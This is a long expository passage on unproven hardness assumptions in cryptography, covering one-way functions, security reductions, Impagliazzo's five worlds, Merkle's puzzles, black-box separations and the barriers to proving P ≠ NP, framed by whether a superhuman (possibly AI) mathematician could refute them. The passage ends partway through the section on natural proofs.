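# Unproven Hardness Assumptions in Cryptography and Whether a Superhuman Mathematician Could Refute Them

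## Hardness assumptions and what it means to refute one

Cryptography keeps messages private, authenticates payments and lets a computer check that a software update comes from its maker. Since the 1970s, cryptographers have based nearly all of it on computational problems. The legitimate user performs an easy step, and undoing that step without the key requires solving a problem for which nobody knows a fast method. Nobody has proved, for any of these problems, that a fast method does not exist, so the security of nearly every cryptosystem is a conjecture. Such a proof would show that at least one one-way function exists (a function that is easy to compute but hard to invert), which would imply that P is different from NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, NP is the class of problems for which it can efficiently check a proposed solution, and whether the two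 are equal is the best-known open question in computer science.

If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP. To see why, suppose that P = NP, and take any function f that is easy to compute. Given an output y, a computer can check a guess x by computing f(x) and comparing it with y. The question "does y have a preimage whose first bit is 0?" is therefore in NP, so a computer can answer it quickly. Repeating this for each later bit, with the earlier bits fixed, gives a complete preimage after n questions, so f is not one-way. Goldreich (2019), in *On the Foundations of Cryptography*, judges that proving the existence of one-way functions looks significantly harder than proving P ≠ NP. He justifies assuming that they exist only by the shared belief of hundreds or thousands of researchers and the fact that several well-studied conjectures imply their existence.

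A few systems are secure without any unproven assumption. The one-time pad combines a message, bit by bit, with a random key of the same length. Every possible message fits the ciphertext under exactly one key, so an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power learns nothing except the length. However, Goldreich points out in *On the Use of Complexity in Cryptography* that perfect secrecy is impossible once the total text is much longer than the key. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kalai (2024), in *Open questions*, mention another exception, one-time message authentication codes, which are tags that reveal tampering and need only a short key. Outside such cases, cryptography depends on the conjecture that one-way functions exist, since private-key encryption and digital signatures exist if and only if one-way functions do. Public-key encryption seems to need a stronger assumption, and it remains possible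 that one-way functions exist but public-key encryption does not, a scenario the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo called Minicrypt.

### One-way functions

Formally, a function f from bit strings to bit strings is one-way if it meets two conditions:

- Some polynomial-time algorithm computes f(x) for every x.
- Take any algorithm A that runs in polynomial time and may toss coins, and any polynomial p. Once n is large enough, A's chance of inverting f on a random n-bit input x stays below 1/p(n). In symbols, Pr[A(f(x), 1ⁿ) ∈ f⁻¹(f(x))] < 1/p(n), counting both the random choice of x and A's coin tosses.

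The string 1ⁿ, which is n ones in a row, gives A enough running time even when f shrinks its input drastically. A succeeds if it finds any preimage, not necessarily the original x. A probability is called negligible if it eventually drops below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p. Cryptographers use this threshold because a negligible event stays rare even if an attacker repeats the attempt a polynomial number of times.

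Multiplication is the standard example. Let x be a pair of random primes of equal length, and let f(x) be their product. A computer can multiply two 1,024-bit primes in far less than a second, but nobody has publicly recovered two such primes from their product when the primes were generated properly. Cryptographers widely believe that f is one-way.

A refutation has to establish the negation of the second condition, which takes only one algorithm A and one polynomial p such that A succeeds with probability at least 1/p(n) for infinitely many n. An algorithm that factored one product in n¹⁰ would be an asymptotic break and would refute the assumption, but it would have no practical use at n = 2,048, where it would succeed once in 2¹¹⁰ attempts. A practical break might not refute the assumption. A method that worked up to 2,048 bits and no further would be a catastrophe for the internet, but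 the conjecture would stand because it is about all sufficiently large n.

### Worst-case and average-case hardness

P ≠ NP is a statement about worst-case hardness. If it is true, then for some problems in NP every efficient algorithm fails on at least some instances. But those instances might be so rare that nobody generating a key would ever hit one. Cryptography therefore needs average-case hardness, meaning that a random instance is hard except with negligible probability.

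The difficulty of factoring depends on how the integer is chosen. Half of all integers are even, so finding a factor of a random large integer is trivial half the time. RSA, the public-key system of Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, uses products of two large random primes because these seem hard to factor. The person who generates an instance must also know its solution. In RSA she does, because she chose the primes, but it is not obvious that every problem that is hard on average has a way to generate hard instances together with their solutions.

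If one-way functions exist, then NP contains search problems that are hard on average, which in turn implies that even randomized algorithms cannot solve everything in NP efficiently. Nobody knows how to prove the converse of either implication. A proof of P ≠ NP would therefore not prove that any cryptosystem in use is secure, as analysts at the brokerage K33 noted about Bitcoin in The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026). Citing the computer scientist Donald Knuth, they added that a proof of P = NP might not help an attacker much either, since it need not provide an algorithm, and any algorithm it did provide might be too slow to run. Whether P equals NP was still an open question at the end of November 2026.

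### What a security reduction proves

When cryptographers call a scheme "provably secure", they nearly always mean that they have a reduction, a proof that anyone who breaks the scheme could use the same method to solve the underlying problem. Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption scheme, which is based on squaring modulo N = pq, is a simple enough example to work through in full.

Suppose that an algorithm B takes N and a square y modulo N and returns a square root of y. Anyone with B can factor N by picking a random r, computing y = r² mod N and running B on y. B returns some s with s² ≡ r² (mod N), so N divides (r − s)(r + s). There are four square roots of y modulo N, and y is the same whichever of them r was, so with probability one half s is neither r nor −r. N then divides the product without dividing either factor, and the greatest common divisor of r − s and N is one of N's two prime factors.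 For example, if N = 77 and r = 10, then y = 23. If B returns 45, the difference is 35, and the greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7. If B works only with probability ε, factoring N takes about 2/ε attempts on average.

So extracting square roots modulo N is as hard as factoring N. The argument doesn't establish whether factoring is hard, and no reduction can. Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) write in *Cryptographic Assumptions* that security proofs of this kind are only as good as the assumptions they rest on. In *The Complexity of Public-Key Cryptography*, Barak (2017) credits reductions with tying many constructions to a few assumptions that are simple to state and widely studied.

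The direction of a reduction also matters. A reduction turns a break of the scheme into a solution of the problem, but the converse need not hold. *Beyond LWE* (Fernandez, 2026), a survey of what a quantum breakthrough on lattice problems would imply, notes that an algorithm for the problem in a signature scheme's security proof removes the reason to trust the scheme but does not by itself produce a forged signature. For RSA, the known reduction runs the other way. Anyone who can factor N can read RSA messages, but nobody has shown that the ability to read RSA messages is enough to factor N.

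A reduction can also lose so much efficiency that it guarantees little at real key sizes. Suppose it runs an attack on the scheme 2³⁰ times. An attack that takes 2⁸⁰ steps then yields an algorithm that solves the underlying problem in 2¹¹⁰ steps. If the best known algorithm already takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the reduction doesn't rule out such an attack, even if the problem is as hard as believed.

### The scale of running times

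Let n be the length of the input in bits. Cryptographers sort algorithms by how their running time grows with n:

- polynomial: at most n^c for some constant c
- quasi-polynomial: 2^((log n)^c) for some constant c above 1, for instance n^(log n)
- subexponential: slower growth than every exponential, though possibly faster than every polynomial
- exponential: 2^(cn) for some constant c above 0

Doubling the key length n multiplies a running time of n³ by 8, multiplies n^(log₂ n) by 2n², and squares 2ⁿ. Users can therefore make an exponential attack impractical with slightly longer keys, but no key they would be willing to use is long enough to do the same against a polynomial attack of low degree.

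For the large middle ground, number theorists use L-notation:

L_N[a, c] = exp( (c + o(1)) · (ln N)^a · (ln ln N)^(1−a) )

Here N is the number to factor or the size of the group, so ln N is proportional to the input length n, and o(1) is a term that tends to zero as N grows. The formula becomes (ln N)^c when a = 0, which is polynomial in n, and N^c when a = 1, which is exponential in n. Running times with a strictly between 0 and 1 are subexponential, and lowering a is a much bigger advance than lowering c. The general number field sieve, the fastest known factoring method for large numbers on conventional computers, runs in about L[1/3, 1.923], according to a partly heuristic analysis.

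These classes describe how running time grows, so an algorithm in a slower-growing class can still take more steps at a given key size. For a 2,048-bit N, the number field sieve takes roughly 2¹¹⁷ steps if we ignore the o(1) term, while a quasi-polynomial algorithm with running time n^(log₂ n) would take 2¹²¹. At 4,096 bits, the sieve takes about 2¹⁵⁷ steps and the quasi-polynomial algorithm would take 2¹⁴⁴. Trial division of the 2,048-bit number would take up to 2¹⁰²⁴ steps.

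Practitioners hold ciphers and hash functions to a stricter standard, counting any attack faster than trying all 2ⁿ keys as a weakness. Barak notes that many designs reputed to be broken still take exponential time to attack.

### The problem families

Almost all deployed cryptography depends on the six families of hardness assumptions below. In August 2024, NIST, the US standards institute, published the standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, for signatures. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Learning with errors is the problem of solving linear equations modulo q when each equation has a small random error.

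| Family | What the attacker must find | A system that rests on it | Growth of the best known general attack, without a quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring | The primes p and q, from N = pq | RSA | Subexponential, L[1/3, 1.923] |
| Discrete logarithms in finite fields | x, from g and g^x modulo a large prime | Diffie–Hellman key exchange | Subexponential, L[1/3, 1.923] |
| Discrete logarithms on elliptic curves | x, from a point P and its multiple xP | Bitcoin's signatures | Exponential, about the square root of the group size |
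| Short lattice vectors and learning with errors | A very short nonzero lattice vector, or the solution of the noisy equations | ML-KEM, ML-DSA | Exponential in the dimension |
| Decoding linear codes | The few errors that someone added to a codeword | McEliece encryption | Exponential, for random codes with a fixed proportion of errors |
| Inverting ciphers and hashes | The key of a cipher, or an input with a given hash | AES (cipher), SLH-DSA (hash-based signatures) | Exponential, close to trying every possibility |

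A large quantum computer would solve the problems in the first three rows in polynomial time using Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm. No efficient quantum algorithm is publicly known for the rest.

Each row covers many assumptions. "Learning with errors is hard" has no definite meaning without a specified number of unknowns, modulus, error size and number of equations the attacker sees. In April 2024, Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm for the problem, then withdrew it within days when others found a bug. According to Fernandez's analysis, even a correct version would have worked only with many equations and small errors, and not for any parameter set in use. It would therefore have refuted one assumption in the row but not the neighbouring ones.

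### Refuted assumptions, broken schemes and faulty software

News of "broken encryption" can refer to three different events. Someone may have found an efficient algorithm for one of the problems in the table, which refutes an assumption. Someone may have found a way to break a particular scheme without solving the underlying problem. Or someone may have found an error in the program that implements the scheme, even though the mathematics is sound.

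Rabin's scheme in its simplest form can be broken without refuting the assumption that factoring is hard. The owner of the key knows p and q and can extract square roots. An attacker who gets the owner's device to return a root of r² has what the reduction above required of B, and factors N after a couple of attempts. The proof was correct and factoring is as hard as before, but the proof covered only attackers who eavesdrop, and this attacker also sends queries to the device.

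Something similar happened to mental poker, a protocol from the inventors of RSA for playing cards without physical cards. Lipton (2010), in *breaking provably secure systems*, recalls noticing that the encryption preserved whether a number is a square modulo the prime in use. That one bit per card let the dealer control who got the aces. Ronald Rivest replied with a fix that stopped the dealer, but the other player could still see a few bits of the dealer's hand, enough to win in the long run. The attack did not require computing a discrete logarithm. Most attacks similarly exploit flaws in one algorithm, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), and breaking one is much easier than showing that every relevant algorithm is breakable.

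An attack can refute one hardness assumption without refuting a closely related one. SIKE, a candidate for standardisation that used maps between elliptic curves (isogenies), was broken in 2022 by attacks that recover the secret map in polynomial time. The attacks use extra points that SIKE users had to publish. They refuted the assumption that finding the secret map is hard even when those points are known, but not the older assumption that finding an isogeny between two curves is hard without them.

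Attackers can exploit faulty software without any new mathematics. If a bad random number generator gives two devices the keys 77 and 91, anyone can find their greatest common divisor, 7, and use it to factor both. Euclid's algorithm finds the common divisor of 2,048-bit keys almost instantly. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the cryptocurrency Ethereum, doubled its protocol security team in November 2026. It explained in a statement reported by The Block that AI models were finding software vulnerabilities and starting to improve on decades-old algorithms, but said this did not mean that AI can or will break the hardness assumptions themselves.

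Whether a superhuman mathematician could undo cryptography is a question about refuting assumptions, and public announcements do not always make clear whether an assumption has been refuted. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies stated that AI companies had disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" but that posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The agencies did not publish the discoveries, and an official declined to name the companies, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the companies had found a faster algorithm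 for a problem in the table, a flaw in one scheme or a bug in someone's code.

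## Impagliazzo's five worlds and the gap between one-way functions and public-key encryption

Cryptography could fail in stages. An algorithm that ended public-key encryption might leave ciphers, hash functions and signatures unharmed, while a fast general method for NP problems would take nearly everything with it. In 1995 Impagliazzo, in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, described five "worlds", one for each way the open questions could turn out. The worlds depend on how many of these four statements are true:

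1. P ≠ NP.
2. Some NP problem is hard on average, for random instances that an efficient program can generate.
3. One-way functions exist.
4. Public-key encryption exists.

Each statement implies the ones before it. For instance, public-key encryption gives a one-way function because the program that generates keys turns random bits into a public key. Anyone who could find random bits that produce a given public key could rerun the program on them and obtain a working private key. Nobody has shown that any of the first three statements implies the next.

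### The five worlds

- Algorithmica: P = NP, so all four statements are false.
- Heuristica: P ≠ NP, but every NP problem is easy on average, for every distribution of instances that an efficient program can generate.
- Pessiland: some NP problem is hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist.
- Minicrypt: one-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not.
- Cryptomania: public-key encryption exists.

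Impagliazzo uses "public-key encryption" to mean any way of agreeing on a secret with a stranger over a channel everyone can read, which cryptographers call key agreement. Barak points out that a key-agreement protocol with only two messages is essentially a public-key encryption scheme, since the first message can serve as the public key.

Heuristica contains hard problems, but finding them is also hard. Impagliazzo illustrates this with a schoolteacher who wants to humiliate the young Gauss by setting him problems he can't solve. In Heuristica the teacher might need a week to find a problem that would take Gauss more than a day, and a year to find one that would take him more than a month. Such problems are useless for cryptography, because the people generating keys would have to work about as hard as the people breaking them, and attackers are usually willing to work much harder than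 ordinary users.

In Pessiland the teacher can easily produce problems that Gauss can't solve, but the teacher can't solve them either. Suppose the teacher had a program that produced hard problems together with their solutions. The map from the program's random bits to the problem would be easy to compute, and in Pessiland every such map is easy to invert. Gauss could find random bits that produce the problem, rerun the program on them and read off a solution.

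Conversely, any efficient way of producing hard problems with known solutions gives a one-way function. One candidate, the planted clique problem, starts from a random graph on n vertices, where each pair is joined with probability one half. Someone secretly picks k vertices and joins them all to one another, so she knows where the clique is. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that finds it when k grows more slowly than √n. If the problem is hard for some k above about 2 log₂ n, the size of the largest clique that would occur by chance, then we don't live in Algorithmica, Heuristica or Pessiland.

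### What survives in each world

| World | Symmetric encryption | Hashing | Signatures | Public-key encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Only with a key as long as all the messages together | No | No | No |
| Heuristica | As in Algorithmica | No | No | No |
| Pessiland | As in Algorithmica | No | No | No |
| Minicrypt | Yes, with a short key | Yes, though full collision resistance may need a further assumption | Yes | No |
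| Cryptomania | Yes | As in Minicrypt | Yes | Yes |

The entries for Minicrypt depend on two theorems. Johan Håstad, Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved that pseudorandom generators can be built from any one-way function, in a paper whose final version appeared in 1999. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random one. Two people who share a short key can therefore expand it and use the result in place of a one-time pad.

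John Rompel proved in 1990 that one-way functions also suffice for digital signatures. Leslie Lamport's simpler scheme shows why this is plausible. To sign a 256-bit message, Alice picks 512 random strings, two for each bit position, and publishes the value of a one-way function f on each. She then reveals the first string for every position where the message bit is 0 and the second where it is 1. Anyone can check the signature by applying f, but a forger who changes even one bit has to invert f.

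Each Lamport key is safe for only one message. To keep signing, Alice has to use each key to sign the next one. The next key is far longer than 256 bits, so she has to hash it first. An attacker who has committed to one input must be unable to find a second input with the same hash, and Rompel built hash functions with this property from any one-way function. Collision resistance is a stronger requirement that nobody can find any two inputs with the same hash. Nobody has derived it from one-way functions alone, and Daniel Simon proved in 1998 that a black-box construction is impossible.

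The loss of public-key encryption would therefore be serious but limited. AI Frontiers describes daily life in Minicrypt, where companies could still sign software updates and cryptocurrencies could continue. Users of messaging apps would have to exchange keys in person, perhaps by scanning a code on each other's phones. Websites and their visitors would need an intermediary that already shares a secret with both, probably distributed on a physical object like a SIM card. That intermediary could read all the traffic or be ordered to hand it over, unless users split its role among, say, five providers and required any three to cooperate to produce a key.

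These are claims about what is possible, but the systems in use today might still need replacing. Most deployed signatures, including Bitcoin's, depend on the same kinds of problems as public-key encryption. A fast algorithm for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves would let thieves forge Bitcoin signatures even if one-way functions existed. Users would then have to move to hash-based signatures such as SLH-DSA. The smallest SLH-DSA signature is 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for the usual elliptic-curve signature.

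Losing one-way functions would do much more damage. Impagliazzo writes that in Algorithmica people would have to identify one another by physical measurements, because anyone could imitate any code. The algorithms that made this imitation possible would also let computers find a proof of any theorem in time roughly proportional to the proof's length and design optimal circuits automatically. Pessiland would offer much less benefit, though the ability to invert every function would still make it possible to learn the behaviour of an unknown program from samples of its input and output.

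The table leaves out cryptography with quantum hardware. Barak and Mahmoody (2008) note in *Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal* that people who can exchange quantum states can agree on a key without any hardness assumption. More recent work suggests that some other quantum cryptography, such as commitments, might be possible even if one-way functions do not exist.

### Which discoveries would reveal a weaker world

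Which world we live in is a mathematical fact that a discovery can reveal but not change. For simplicity, Impagliazzo assumed that the inhabitants of each world know every algorithm that exists there. Without that assumption, people could live in Algorithmica and bank safely online for centuries because nobody had found the algorithm that would break their encryption.

Suppose researchers currently believe that they live in Cryptomania. Each further loss would take a different discovery:

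- To show that public-key encryption is impossible, someone would need a method that breaks every key-agreement protocol, including protocols that nobody has invented yet.
- To show that one-way functions do not exist either, it would be enough to invert one particular function, which Levin constructed.
- To show that NP problems are easy on average, someone would have to solve almost all random instances of a problem that is complete for average-case complexity, meaning that every other NP problem reduces to it on average.
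- To show that P = NP, someone would need an efficient algorithm that solves every instance of one NP-complete problem (a problem to which every problem in NP reduces).

Levin's function takes the text of a program M and a string x. It runs M on x for a limited number of steps, such as the square of the length of x, and outputs M together with the result. If any one-way function exists, some fixed program computes one within that limit, after padding the input if necessary. A random input to Levin's function contains that program with a probability that doesn't shrink as x gets longer. An algorithm that inverted Levin's function on nearly all inputs would therefore invert every one-way function.

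In 1995 Impagliazzo could not see how anyone would begin to break all key-agreement protocols at once. Ten years later, Danny Harnik and colleagues showed how to combine candidate protocols into one that is secure if at least one of the candidates is. This leads to a universal protocol, which is secure if any key-agreement protocol is, so a general attack on it would show that we are not in Cryptomania.

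Fast algorithms for factoring, discrete logarithms, lattices and codes would leave the internet without trusted public-key encryption, though it would still be an open question whether some undiscovered scheme is secure. Barak imagines a mathematician who finds algorithms for factoring and discrete logarithms in December 1977, months after the public first heard of RSA. Although the underlying mathematics would be the same as it is for us, he thinks scientists might then have concluded that public-key encryption was inherently impossible and treated later proposals as insecure until proven otherwise.

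### Merkle's puzzles

Researchers have tried to close the gap between Minicrypt and Cryptomania by building public-key encryption from one-way functions alone. Ralph Merkle made the first attempt in 1974, before RSA existed. For a course project at Berkeley, he proposed a method for agreeing on a secret over an open channel, but the instructor rejected it.

In the version Merkle published in 1978, Alice prepares, say, 1,000 puzzles. Each is a different random secret encrypted with a deliberately weak key, which has only 1,000 possible values. She sends all the puzzles to Bob, who picks one at random and tries keys until it opens, which takes about 500 attempts. He then announces a hash of the secret he found. Alice looks up which of her secrets has that hash, and now both know the same secret.

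Eve, who is listening, sees the puzzles and the hash but doesn't know which puzzle Bob opened. She has to open them one after another until she finds a secret with the right hash. This takes about 500 puzzles at about 500 attempts each, or about 250,000 attempts in all. If Alice and Bob do n steps of work, Eve needs on the order of n² steps.

The quadratic gap is too small to provide much security. Suppose Alice and Bob's computers perform a billion steps per second, and they use a billion puzzles with a billion possible keys each. Eve would need about eight years on one such computer, but only about four minutes on a million of them. At 32 bytes per puzzle, Alice would also have to send 32 gigabytes to agree on a single key. A quantum computer would eliminate even the quadratic gap, because Eve could use Grover's search algorithm to break Merkle's original protocol in about as many steps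 as Alice and Bob use.

The gap grows as computers get faster, because Alice and Bob can use a larger n. Eli Biham, Yaron Goren and Yuval Ishai proved in 2008 that a nearly quadratic gap is possible if some one-way function takes about 2^(n/2) time to invert. A weak form of key agreement could therefore exist even in Minicrypt. Merkle believed that an exponential gap should be possible. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman soon proposed a protocol that might have one, but it uses the algebra of exponentiation modulo a prime as well as the general difficulty of inverting functions.

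### Why one-way functions alone seem too weak

Impagliazzo and Rudich (1990), in *Limits on the Provable Consequences of One-way Permutations*, explain a theorem they first published in 1989, which limits what any protocol of Merkle's kind can achieve. They give Alice, Bob and Eve access to a random oracle, a function with random outputs that they can use only by submitting inputs and reading the answers. A random oracle is an ideal one-way function, since nobody can find a preimage except by trying inputs. They prove that if Alice and Bob each make at most n queries, Eve can learn their key with only polynomially many queries in n. The original bound was about n⁶ log n.

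In a protocol without an oracle, Alice's run is a random one among all the runs consistent with the conversation. If P = NP, Eve can efficiently sample another random run of Alice's side that fits the same conversation. From Bob's point of view, Eve's sample and Alice's actual run have the same distribution, so Eve finds Bob's secret exactly as often as Alice does.

With an oracle, Alice and Bob may also have submitted some of the same inputs, which don't appear in their conversation. In Merkle's protocol, Bob opens a puzzle by repeating a query that Alice made when she created it. Eve therefore needs to find these shared queries. After each message from Bob, she samples about 1000·n·log n imaginary runs of Bob's program that fit everything she has seen so far, and submits every query in them to the real oracle. After each message from Alice, she does the same with Alice's program.

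Suppose Alice now makes a query that, given what Eve knows, Bob has already made with probability at least 1/(10n). Each of Eve's samples contains that query with about the same probability, so the chance that all of them miss it is at most (1 − 1/(10n))^(1000·n·log n), or about n^(−100). Eve could therefore miss only queries that Bob was unlikely to have made, and over n rounds the risk of missing a shared query adds up to about one in ten.

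Most of the full proof deals with a flaw in this argument. Alice may know slightly more about Bob than Eve does, because even knowing that Eve hasn't yet missed a shared query makes Alice's run and Bob's dependent. Impagliazzo and Rudich proved that this dependence can distort at most n of the samples Eve takes after each message, while the rest behave as if the two runs were independent. Barak and Mahmoody found an attack that needs fewer queries. Eve tracks the joint distribution of both runs and submits only queries whose probability of occurring in them is above roughly 1/(100n). Alice and Bob make at most 2n queries between them, so the expected number of Eve's queries is at most about 2n × 100n = 200n². The real calculation is harder because the probabilities change with every message and answer.

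In their theorem, Alice makes up to *a* queries and Bob up to *b*. If they agree on a key with probability ρ, then for any δ between 0 and ρ, Eve can find Bob's key with probability at least ρ − δ using at most 400*ab*/δ² queries. For example, if Alice and Bob make 1,000 queries each and always agree, Eve can find the key nine times in ten with at most 40 billion queries. The constant is large, but the bound grows only quadratically, so no protocol that uses only a random oracle can beat Merkle's by more than a constant factor.

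Barak and Mahmoody's improvement ruled out a sixth-power gap, which would have been ample security in practice. Under the 1989 theorem, a protocol that took Alice and Bob 10⁹ operations to run could still have taken Eve 10⁵⁴ to break.

The theorem also explains why researchers had failed to derive public-key encryption from one-way functions. Suppose someone had a black-box construction of key agreement that worked for every one-way function, with a proof that used both the function and the attacker only by querying them. The construction would then work with a random oracle. Eve breaks it with a polynomial number of queries, so the proof would convert her attack into a method for inverting the random oracle with a polynomial number of queries, which is impossible. A proof that looks inside the attacker's program is not ruled out, but Impagliazzo and Rudich show that it would also establish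 P ≠ NP. *Notions of Reducibility between Cryptographic Primitives* explains that the result extends to public-key encryption, trapdoor permutations and oblivious transfer, because a black-box construction of any of these would also give key agreement.

### What the separation leaves open

The theorem rules out a method of proof, but it does not show that we live in Minicrypt. If factoring is hard in the way cryptographers believe, then public-key encryption exists, and the statement "if one-way functions exist, then public-key encryption exists" is true simply because its conclusion is. Impagliazzo and Rudich wrote that most people believed both the hypothesis and the conclusion. Their attack does not help break RSA or Diffie–Hellman, which use specific functions with properties that a random oracle lacks.

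The theorem also does not apply to constructions that use the function's code. Impagliazzo and Rudich knew of one example, an identification scheme by Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir. Alice publishes f(x) and later proves that she knows x without revealing anything about it. She needs the circuit that computes f to construct the proof, so the scheme does not work when f is available only as an oracle.

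Nico Döttling and Sanjam Garg provided a more striking example in 2017 with identity-based encryption, in which a person's name or email address serves as the public key and a central authority issues the matching private key. Other researchers had proved that no black-box construction could obtain this from trapdoor permutations, or from groups in which a standard version of the Diffie–Hellman problem is hard. Döttling and Garg obtained it from the assumption that nobody can compute g^(ab) from g^a and g^b, and they did not need the special groups that earlier schemes required. They used garbled circuits, which are encoded programs that someone can run on one input without learning anything else about them. These programs carry out the cryptographic operations, so the construction needs the code of those operations.

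Researchers can therefore get around a black-box separation years after it is proved, by using non-black-box techniques. But Döttling and Garg started from an assumption that already gave public-key encryption and built a more powerful kind. Nobody has built ordinary public-key encryption from an arbitrary one-way function, although researchers have known since 1989 which techniques they would have to avoid.

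One possible route is program obfuscation. Barak describes a scheme in which Alice picks a secret x₀ and publishes y₀ = G(x₀), where G is a pseudorandom generator. To send her a bit, Bob writes a program that outputs the bit if its input x satisfies G(x) = y₀, and 0 otherwise. He scrambles the program and sends it to Alice, who runs it on x₀. The scrambling must satisfy indistinguishability obfuscation, meaning nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that have the same size and give the same output on every input. When Barak wrote in 2017, however, all the candidate methods for such scrambling required much stronger assumptions than lattice-based encryption does.

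### Barak's argument about structure

No one has proved that one-way functions are enough for public-key encryption, so it depends on particular problems. In 1995 Impagliazzo was worried by how few there were. He wrote that every secure public-key system then known was a variant of RSA, Rabin's scheme or Diffie–Hellman, and that "the existence of public-key cryptography is fragile at best." His list omitted McEliece's code-based system of 1978, and the main lattice-based systems came later. More than two decades later, Barak still counted only two well-studied families, one consisting of factoring and discrete logarithms (including those on elliptic curves) and the other of lattices and codes.

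There are many more candidates for one-way functions than for public-key encryption. Barak writes that "you can't throw a rock without hitting a one-way function". His candidates include ordinary ciphers and hash functions, planted cliques, and a function proposed by Goldreich in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. Another, from Timothy Gowers, composes a long sequence of random operations that each scramble only three bits. Barak thinks almost any sufficiently long mixture of simple operations will be hard to invert, unless it has a special property such as linearity.

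Designers of public-key encryption seem to need such properties, although designers of ciphers can avoid them. In Oded Regev's lattice scheme, for example, the public key is a list of learning-with-errors equations modulo q, and the private key is their solution. To encrypt a bit, Bob adds and subtracts the equations at random, and shifts the result by about q/2 if the bit is 1. Alice can read the bit because the errors still add up to a small number. The scheme works because a sum of linear equations is another linear equation, which is also why Gaussian elimination could quickly solve the system if there were no errors. Barak observes that many of the best algorithms rely on cancellations of this kind. Bitansky, Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan (2016) make the same point about factoring, discrete logarithms and lattices in *Structure vs Hardness through the Obfuscation Lens*, writing that the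 structure which may enable advanced cryptography also puts the hardness of these problems in question.

Barak adds that the theory of one-way functions is simpler. Cryptographers have shown that almost every cryptographic task requires a one-way function, so the existence of one-way functions is the weakest assumption they could make. Nobody has shown that public-key encryption requires learning with errors to be hard, and that problem could be easy even if some other public-key scheme were secure.

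The natural reply is that the families are mathematically diverse. Factoring concerns integer multiplication, lattice problems concern distances in high-dimensional space, and isogeny schemes concern maps between elliptic curves. Barak admits that his grouping is subjective, since lattices and codes are also commutative groups, and that some readers will see no crisis. He also notes that nobody knows of reductions between factoring, discrete logarithms and learning with errors, so an algorithm for one would not automatically solve the others.

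Barak tried to increase the diversity himself in 2010, when he designed a scheme with Benny Applebaum and Avi Wigderson. Its public key is a random-looking network of inputs and outputs, and its private key is a small set of outputs that together depend on fewer inputs than expected. An attacker can find this set in about n^(log n) steps, so the scheme's security is at best quasi-polynomial. The scheme looks combinatorial, but Barak is unsure whether it is new, because the set can be described as a short linear dependency, which is close to what an attacker looks for in a code.

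The diversity of the problems makes it less likely that one algorithm would break every scheme, but the lack of known reductions between them is weak evidence that they are independent. Nobody knew a reduction between factoring and discrete logarithms modulo a prime in 1994, when Shor's quantum algorithm solved both by finding the period of a function. As far as anyone knows, a mathematician without a quantum computer would need separate discoveries for factoring, elliptic curves, lattices and codes, but two or more of these problems might share an unnoticed weakness.

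## Why nobody can yet prove that the problems are hard

Since the early 1970s, complexity theorists have looked for proofs that problems like these are hard. Any such proof would also establish P ≠ NP, which nobody has managed to do. Three times, researchers found a feature common to most of the proof methods then in use and showed that no method with that feature can settle P versus NP. These results, known as barriers, are relativization (1975), natural proofs (1994) and algebrization (2008).

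### Relativization

An oracle is an imaginary device that tells a program, in a single step, whether a string belongs to some fixed set, however long the answer would take to compute. In *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question*, Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975) constructed two sets, A and B, such that P = NP if all programs can query an oracle for A, but P ≠ NP if they can all query an oracle for B instead.

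A can be any complete problem for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. With A's help, a polynomial-time program can solve any problem in PSPACE by translating it into a question about A. An NP machine with the same help can't do more, because polynomial memory is enough to try all its guesses and work out A's answers directly. With A's help, P and NP therefore both equal PSPACE.

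B is harder to construct. The construction uses the question "does B contain a string of length n?", which an NP machine can answer by guessing a string and checking it with one query. Baker and colleagues go through the list of all polynomial-time programs and make each one answer wrongly at some length. For each program, they pick a new length n, large enough that the program can't query all 2ⁿ strings of that length in time, and run the program. If it answers yes, they put no string of that length into B. If it answers no, they add one that it didn't query. For example, at n = 100, a program limited to n³ steps can query at most a million of the roughly 10³⁰ strings.

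A proof relativizes if it still works when every program in it gets the same oracle. No relativizing proof can settle whether P = NP, because its conclusion would have to hold with both oracle A, where P = NP, and oracle B, where P ≠ NP. This rules out diagonalization, the method of going through all programs and making each one fail, which theorists had used to prove that some problems need exponential time. It also rules out any general recipe for turning NP machines into fast ordinary programs.

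### Natural proofs

Many theorists then turned to Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. Any polynomial-time program can be converted into circuits with polynomially many gates, one circuit for each input length. Showing that some NP problem needs more than polynomially many gates would therefore prove P ≠ NP. In the 1980s researchers proved bounds of this strength for restricted circuits, but progress on general circuits stalled.

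Razborov and Rudich (1999), in *Natural Proofs*, a paper they first released in 1994, offered an explanation. The successful proofs all picked out a property of Boolean functions, showed that no function with small circuits has it, and showed that the target function does. The properties met three conditions, where the truth table of a function is the list of its 2ⁿ outputs:

- Constructive: a program can decide whether a function has the property in time polynomial in the length of the truth table, which is 2^(O(n)).
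- Large: a random function has the property with probability at least 2^(−cn), for some constant c.
- Useful: any sequence of functions with the property needs circuits that grow faster than every polynomial (or, in the restricted cases, more than small circuits of the restricted kind).

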